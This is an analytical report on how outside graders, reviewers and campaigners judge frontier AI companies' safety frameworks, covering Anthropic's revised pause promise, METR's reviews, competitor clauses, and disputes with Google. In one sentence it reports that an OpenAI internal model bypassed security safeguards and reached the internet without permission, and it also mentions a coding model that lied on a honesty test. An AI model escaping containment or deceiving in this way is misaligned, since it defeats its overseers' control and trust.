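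The grades also describe only the situation in February 2025, before xAI had finalised its framework. A small group can react to a deadline faster than academics can, but it then has to check sixteen companies' websites indefinitely to keep its grades current.

### Reviewers with inside access

All the methods so far depend on companies' public statements or on leaks. METR recently looked at private evidence at Anthropic and found a problem that public documents could not have revealed.

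In August 2026, Anthropic published one of the regular risk reports that its safety framework requires. One section covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less confident in the unpublished version. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic's staff thought this was more likely too high than too low, but they also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

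METR's evaluators used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agree with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but think the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

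Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence was literally true. A scorer answering yes or no on whether Anthropic reports on this risk would have given it the point. An expert on the institute's panel would have had to assume that the sentence was a fair summary. Only someone who had read both versions could see that Anthropic had left most of the doubt out of the published one.

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it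 free use of its models for the work.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They based this mainly on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. The team guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

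With this much uncertainty, nobody could say confidently whether the company is just below two or just above it. A precise threshold makes clear what would count as crossing it, but when the measurement is this rough, the company can still choose wording that keeps it on the safer side.

#### What the public doesn't get to see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is a real concern, particularly in an assessment of how dangerous fast progress might be. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers of the redacted version couldn't tell the difference.

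METR negotiated some protection against this. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows, much as the institute's panel has to trust the companies.

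The terms have varied between reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, without the interviews and wider data, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

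METR's record suggests that access hasn't made it reluctant to criticize developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

The bigger limitation is that METR's November work covered only one kind of risk at one company, which had agreed to let it in. Other developers' public statements may be at least as selective as Anthropic's sentence about a factor of two. The work therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is less honest than a rival whose private drafts no outsider has read. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". METR's evaluators now have much better access than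 outsiders had then, but they can't require a company to let them in or to act on what they find.

### Why the rankings differ

Three of the scoring exercises cover several of the same companies:

| Company | White House study, evidence to December 2024 | SaferAI's framework scores, 2025 | AI Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
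| Google | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 |

The developers rank in a fairly stable order. Anthropic and OpenAI always take the top two places, separated by one point in both the White House study and SaferAI's scores. Google and Meta come next, in either order, followed by xAI.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the graders share material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence as a starting point, though its own panel did the grading. All three groups also read many of the same company documents, so if those documents make a company look better than it is, all three rankings will overrate it.

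Whether Google or Meta ranks higher depends on what the graders looked at. For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded only the written frameworks. The institute's panel, which put Google ahead in all six domains, also considered factors such as testing, governance and harm to users. The panel was also reading newer versions of the frameworks, because both companies updated them in April 2026, after SaferAI had scored them.

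OpenAI's ranking changes far more when a tracker measures something different. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, including training data and basic facts about how the models are built. Among the six companies it scored every year from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI fell from second to last, while Anthropic rose to second. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and several others scored zero for basic information about the model itself.

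OpenAI can therefore rank first for publishing evidence about its White House promises and last for disclosing what goes into its models, because the White House pledge covered reporting on capabilities, limits and safety tests but not training data. A headline that ranks companies by "transparency" or "safety" doesn't show which questions the ranking is based on, and the choice of questions can matter more than how carefully the answers were scored.

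### Do the grades reward good reporting or good conduct?

A company can improve its position in most of these rankings by writing more, which gives large companies with policy teams an advantage. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index concern whether a company has signed pledges, endorsed statements, submitted reports or returned surveys. A company gets credit for filling in the institute's survey, and can also use it to describe how well it is carrying out its own framework.

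The institute's staff acknowledge that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. They therefore concentrate on indicators where the evidence shows meaningful differences, and add evidence that companies don't control, such as independent tests, news reports and court cases. For the 2026 edition, they added an indicator on major safety incidents and how companies responded.

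The institute's answer works well for harms that happen in public, such as those from Grok's images, but badly for anything that happens only inside a company. That includes most of what the Seoul pledge covers, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons and decisions to overrule the safety team.

Disclosure can also lower a company's marks. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it revealed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. No other company got that recommendation, although the others may do the same thing or worse. An executive who notices this might decide to disclose less next time.

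Anthropic had a similar experience. It got the institute's best grade for information sharing, a B+, and then showed its private report to METR, which found the public version too reassuring. Nobody could have made that criticism without Anthropic's cooperation. Disclosure gives other people something to check, which is probably the best reason to reward it even when it doesn't prove good conduct. Graders could strengthen the incentive by marking a company down at least as much for refusing to answer a question as for giving an unflattering answer.

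A more direct test would be whether companies with higher grades go on to have fewer safety incidents. But outsiders often learn about incidents from the companies themselves, so a company that never looked for them, or never reported them, would have a cleaner record. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, three of the institute's top four, disclosed the incidents that preceded the White House accord.

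## How companies revise and apply their own safety rules

A grade or review describes a company's rules on a particular date, and the company can change them afterward. If managers expect a model to reach a threshold before the required safeguards are ready, they can revise the threshold or the safeguard requirements first. They can then truthfully report that the company followed its policy, because it complied with the version in force.

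### Changing a rule before it applies

Anthropic made a small change of this kind in May 2025. Its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Until then, all its models had needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, and it required the company to protect their weights against thieves other than governments.

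Until May 2025, the only insiders that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone with standing access to the systems that handle model weights or the right to request temporary access. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month, the standard it had to meet therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

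Anthropic published the change along with its reasons. It argued that people trying to build weapons were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't affect the risk much. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made it that month if it could have met the broader standard.

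Anthropic has a procedure for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect. This makes changes somewhat harder. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pushed for that rewrite for about a year. But nobody outside the company's own governance can block a change.

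Anthropic's change log records several earlier revisions that loosened its commitments. In October 2024, the company extended the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter gap had left teams too little time to test thoroughly. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

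Other revisions made the policy stricter. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an April 2026 update let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and a July update required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted them. Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks to correct mistakes from 2023, when the first ones were written. But they can also use that power to escape inconvenient rules, and they can give a respectable reason in either case.

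### Anthropic's promise to pause

The biggest revision came on 24 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table compares it with version 2.2.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The overall promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep risks acceptable | Recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
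| If safeguards aren't ready | "we will pause training" until the security standard is in place | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Security against governments | Required "at minimum" for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic itself promises research projects on stronger security |
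| If rivals lack safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | The stronger safeguards are no longer a unilateral commitment |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model needed ASL-3 protection and the company couldn't provide it, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which kind of protection was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions rarely, if ever.

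In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, is containing catastrophic risk. In the first case, the promise lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it lasts until Anthropic's own safeguards are at least as good as its competitors'. The company also keeps some promises that don't depend on anyone else, including maintaining its ASL-3 protections.

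Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards, and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Every version of Anthropic's safety policy has had some kind of clause that lets the company relax its safeguards or decline to pause depending on what competitors do. In 2023, Anthropic reserved this for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used that clause, it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models,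 and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Williams and Freund conclude from this clause, in footnote 17, that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. But many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Someone who took a job there because of the promise would have had to read the footnote to learn how easily it could lapse.

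Anthropic announced the change openly. Its main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic removed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". In each risk report, it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

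Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to proceed even if it considers the risk from the industry as a whole to be high, which is hard to reconcile with its pause commitment in the Seoul pledge. Anthropic could resolve the conflict by defining an intolerable risk as one that its own models add, which the Seoul text allows.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall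 risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI announced the clause when it published the new framework. It reasoned that a rival's unprotected system would raise the overall danger and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even to a rival that was about to pass a threshold. But staying more protective than a careless rival may not require much. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 when a rival released a dangerous model with a score of 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet that condition. It would then have to rely on its own judgement that the drop didn't add much risk.

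Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In a revised framework announced in February 2025, it added that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned, much as Anthropic did a year later, that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them.

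Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level if safeguards couldn't reduce the risk. The framework's "uniquely enable" threshold has much the same effect as a competitor clause, because Meta's model stops being unique once a rival releases one that could help with the same attack. Meta published a new version of the framework in April 2026. That July, Axios reported that the AI Safety Index's reviewers counted Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

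### The case against pausing alone

In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument assumes that competitors would continue at about the same speed whatever Anthropic did. It also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, because the company does safety research and influences governments and rivals. Someone who thinks Anthropic mostly speeds up the race would see its absence as a benefit.

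Karnofsky makes a different argument, which would apply even to a company with no competitors close behind. Under the old policy, staff knew that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could force Anthropic to stop work and do it great commercial harm. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, Gallagher reports that Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company that judges its own models, as Anthropic did, can become less honest when an honest finding would severely harm it.

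The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

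Karnofsky expects a company to lose confidence that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. If it paused during that period, other developers and governments might dismiss it as alarmist, leaving it with little influence when better evidence arrived. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

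Some of the highest safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments' top-priority operations is "currently not possible", and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels it had left undefined loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund agree that admitting the constraint is better than leaving a promise in place that the company won't follow.

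### Whether a conditional promise can slow a race

Critics reply that a promise that lapses when rivals go ahead can't slow a race, because in a race rivals do go ahead. Suppose companies A and B each promise to pause unless the other is racing. If both are paused and can see this, the promises may keep them paused. But if A thinks B is about to start, A can start first and B can then follow, so both end up racing without breaking their promises.

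Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' caution applies only if it has strong evidence about every rival that has highly capable models or is about to have them. A single careless or secretive company would keep the promise from applying, and this becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If there were five such rivals, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting the evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

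The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead doesn't require its rivals to cooperate, but its effect depends on the size of the lead. In the pseudonymous LessWrong forum essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for safety. If that is right, Anthropic could fully keep this promise and delay by only a few weeks.

An unconditional promise works better only if the company would keep it. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate a serious loss of returns. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If these sceptics are right, the old wording wouldn't have stopped a race either.

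Anthropic's promise might still have done some good. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead would be less alarming than a pause. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their own promises, without copying its new reports. Their argument assumes that governments and rivals pay attention to what Anthropic does, while Kaplan's assumes that rivals mostly don't.

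The two sides agree more about the remedy. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations. Gallagher similarly thinks the old policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". Williams and Freund add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

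### When a written rule made a difference

The clearest case is from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company couldn't show that its new model was safely below the threshold for help with weapons. Its policy required it to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards without proof that they were necessary. To comply, it developed filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic credits the policy with making such protections a condition of launching. The company had just narrowed the part of the policy about insiders, but the written rule was still the main reason it applied the safeguards.

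Other companies have read their rules in ways that reduced what they had to do. Gallagher gives three examples:

- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards in case such a model pursued aims of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found nothing ambiguous about it.
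- The same month, Google released an updated reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson pointed to those for Gemini 3 Pro, then said Google had done more tests.
- In August 2025, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

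The xAI rule was unusually easy to check because it had a number and a named test, but xAI avoided it by deciding which models the rule covered. Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly gave the company power to interpret its own rules. If the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the wording in the next update.

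#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

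The Mythos decision was one of the most cautious any developer had made about a release, but Anthropic's policy didn't require it. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks at the time. Version 2.2 had listed them as a danger to keep under review and mentioned "tiered access controls or phased deployments" as possible responses, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations. Anthropic chose to take the precaution two months later.

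#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks. When it announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out "Critical" capability in GPT-6 Astra, its framework required safeguards during development as well as at release. The rule therefore affected when OpenAI had to act, but the company's leaders still decided which safeguards were enough. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" and released it, so in practice its highest threshold didn't require a model to stay private.

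Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

#### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It had reworded that threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 asked whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By July, Anthropic would count the threshold as met in either of two situations:

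1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
2. It could "observe or expect" AI progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It also had to be plausible that automation was a substantial cause and that progress would accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9), or two years' growth in one. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough to achieve this.

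The July revision also excluded from the threshold the case where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to cover runaway acceleration, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In November, Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The word "expect" mattered because a rule that covered only observed progress would have let the company wait. But Anthropic still made the forecast itself, and it could consider METR's outside estimate without having to follow it.

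The consequences show how much the February rewrite changed. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed, at minimum, security against theft by governments. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had interpreted that threshold as two years of progress in one, as it did in version 3.0. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes:

- research into stronger security;
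- central records of all critical AI development;
- systematic checks of how its models behave;
- risk reports that at least one independent outsider reviews.

These are real obligations, but none requires the company to stop training if it can't keep governments from stealing its weights. The milder consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to announce that it had met the threshold, as Karnofsky's argument would imply.

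#### The delay of November 2026

Twenty days later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Lotz reports that it delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve future models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

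Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the company's belief in five principles for future legislation. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks developers need to slow down enough to manage the dangers.

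Nine months after Kaplan said that Anthropic stopping training wouldn't help anyone, the company temporarily held off training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its policy allowed this because an April revision had added that Anthropic might pause even in situations the policy didn't cover. It would be hard to argue that Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead required it to hold off, since OpenAI was close behind.

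The decision weakens the claim that commercial pressure rules out any unilateral delay. It provides less evidence about long delays, because a company can make up a month or two much more easily than a year. The January date is checkable, but Anthropic could move it. The company would also still decide which models advance the frontier enough for the 14-day wait to apply.

People who trust Anthropic may be content to leave such decisions to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands made at great sacrifice, but finds other decisions "deeply disappointing". Outsiders who rely on a company's discretion have to predict which kind of decision it will make next.

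### The 2023 pledges after the change of administration

The White House commitments had no revision procedure. After President Trump replaced the administration that had collected them in January 2025, only some of the sixteen signatories said they would keep their commitments. The others didn't have to announce a decision.

The pledge was worded to last until regulation replaced it, and Congress had passed none, so a signatory that stopped red-teaming in February 2025 would have broken its word. But the new administration had little interest in enforcing a promise made to its predecessor.

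Anthropic stood by its voluntary commitments but sent mixed signals about them. Around the end of February 2025, it removed the White House commitments from its transparency website. The Midas Project noticed, and after press coverage Anthropic said it remained committed to them. That May, Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its safety policy that the policy helped satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 mentions neither, though Anthropic hasn't withdrawn from either and may only have shortened the policy's introduction.

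Readers can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy to find the date the company removed its promise to pause. Nobody keeps a similar record for the White House commitments, so a company could have abandoned them at any time since January 2025 without the date being recorded.

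## What vagueness costs public pressure

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly has to fear the response of reporters, customers, staff and legislators. Each of them has more reason to act if the others will too. A customer who cancels a contract alone gives up a useful product and changes very little, and an engineer who resigns alone loses a salary. A reporter wants an accusation that will hold up when the company's press office responds. To act together, these groups need to agree that the company broke its promise, and each needs to know that the others agree.

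Vague wording makes it harder to agree on whether a company has kept its commitments. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments for Wang and colleagues disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, even though they used the same documents. A busy member of parliament who hears conflicting accounts from a campaigner and the company will often leave the matter alone.

### What a breach costs the company

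A simple expression shows how much this matters:

expected cost of a breach = chance that someone notices × chance that people judge it a breach × damage if they do

Suppose a company could gain $25 million by releasing a model before its safety report is ready. There is a 50% chance that outsiders would notice, and if they agreed that the company had broken its word, it would lose $100 million in business and goodwill. The table keeps these figures fixed and varies only the chance that outsiders who notice would agree.

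| What the company promised | Chance of notice | Chance people judge it a breach | Damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full safety report on the day of release | 50% | 90% | $100 million | $45 million |
| A safety report within a reasonable time | 50% | 40% | $100 million | $20 million |
| To be appropriately transparent | 50% | 10% | $100 million | $5 million |

A company that cared only about money would keep the first promise and break the other two. Better monitoring wouldn't make it keep the vaguest one. Even if outsiders were certain to notice, the expected cost of breaking that promise would rise only to $10 million, well below the $25 million gain.

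Vague wording also reduces the reward for good behaviour, because critics can accuse a company that did nothing wrong. Suppose the company publishes a full report on the day of release. Almost nobody could call that a breach of the first promise, but there might be an 8% chance that people would call it a breach of the third because they wanted more detail. Publishing would then save the company only $1 million, by lowering the expected cost from $5 million to $4 million.

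These numbers are invented, and the three terms aren't really independent, because the damage grows with the number of people who agree. Many managers also keep promises because they think they should. But the expression separates three ways an accusation can fail, and a different one was the main weakness in each dispute below.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google had promised three times to report on its models: in the White House commitments, the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. None of the passages that Google's critics later quoted gives a deadline for these reports.

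On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, instead told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release and that Google would publish a card when it launched the production version. Yet TIME reports that by the time Doshi spoke, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

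The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that can't meet even their most basic transparency commitments are releasing models too quickly. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt frontier AI development, then protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its promises. It called the protest its biggest yet (PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025)). Its volunteers also emailed their MPs, and on 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis,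 Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by then, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and 63 have now signed. They sit in Westminster and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and come from more than ten parties.

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) calls Google's release of the model "a troubling breach of trust" and says this is "not a matter of semantics or technicalities", but much of the dispute was about exactly that. PauseAI's briefing for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late, and Google maintained that it had tested the model in time.

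PauseAI made a stronger claim about the promise to explain outsiders' involvement. It thought Google had "explicitly" violated this promise by not telling reporters whether governments had tested the model. This is the better argument, because reporters asked Google directly and it didn't answer. But the promise doesn't clearly require a company to explain this for every model, by a particular time, or to anyone who asks. Google could argue that the line about outside testers in its April document counts as an explanation, even if a poor one.

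Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its release. Critics could reasonably see this as an admission, since a government body can't help prevent a harmful release that has already happened. Even so, under the Seoul text a company considers outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the home government it mentions would be the American one in Google's case.

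The British government had co-hosted the summit where Google signed, so it could have settled the argument. In July, an MP asked what assessment ministers had made of Google's compliance. Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *Google*, a written answer from the science department, that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. Clark welcomed a framework that Google had recently published but didn't say whether Google had complied.

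Google still disclosed more once the letter came out. It had avoided naming its testers since April, and it now named some of them. That November, it published a separate safety report for its next major model, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms as testers of Gemini 3 and announced a broader partnership with the institute. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but legal requirements in California and Europe were also approaching, and Google never said that the campaign had changed its practice. Within months, a similar dispute arose over the updated Deep Think mode, which Google released without new safety results.

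In their letter, the parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, but they also asked it for a definition of deployment, a timeline for safety reports, and the names and dates of outside tests. The pledge would have needed roughly these details for everyone to agree on whether Google had broken it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Early access for the UK's institute

The Google dispute was about the meaning of a text. The next one was about whether the companies had made the promise at all.

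In June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models, though it was unclear what they would share (The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023)). Five months later, governments and companies discussed testing at the Bletchley Park summit. People described the outcome in increasingly strong terms:

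- In the chair's statement, UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together on testing.
- Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before their release.
- In a second UK Government paper, countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.
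- A headline read "Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing" (Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023)).

The chair's statement is the closest thing to an agreed text, and it contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. Its firmest passage on outside testing is about governments, which recognise a growing role in making sure someone evaluates the frontier models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meant the United States.

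In spring 2024, Politico reported that those three companies had not let the UK institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, covered the story in its newsletter under the heading "AI Labs Fail to Uphold Safety Commitments to UK AI Safety Institute". It said the companies had committed to sharing their models before deployment, and took the episode as a strong sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep commitments that conflict with their business interests.

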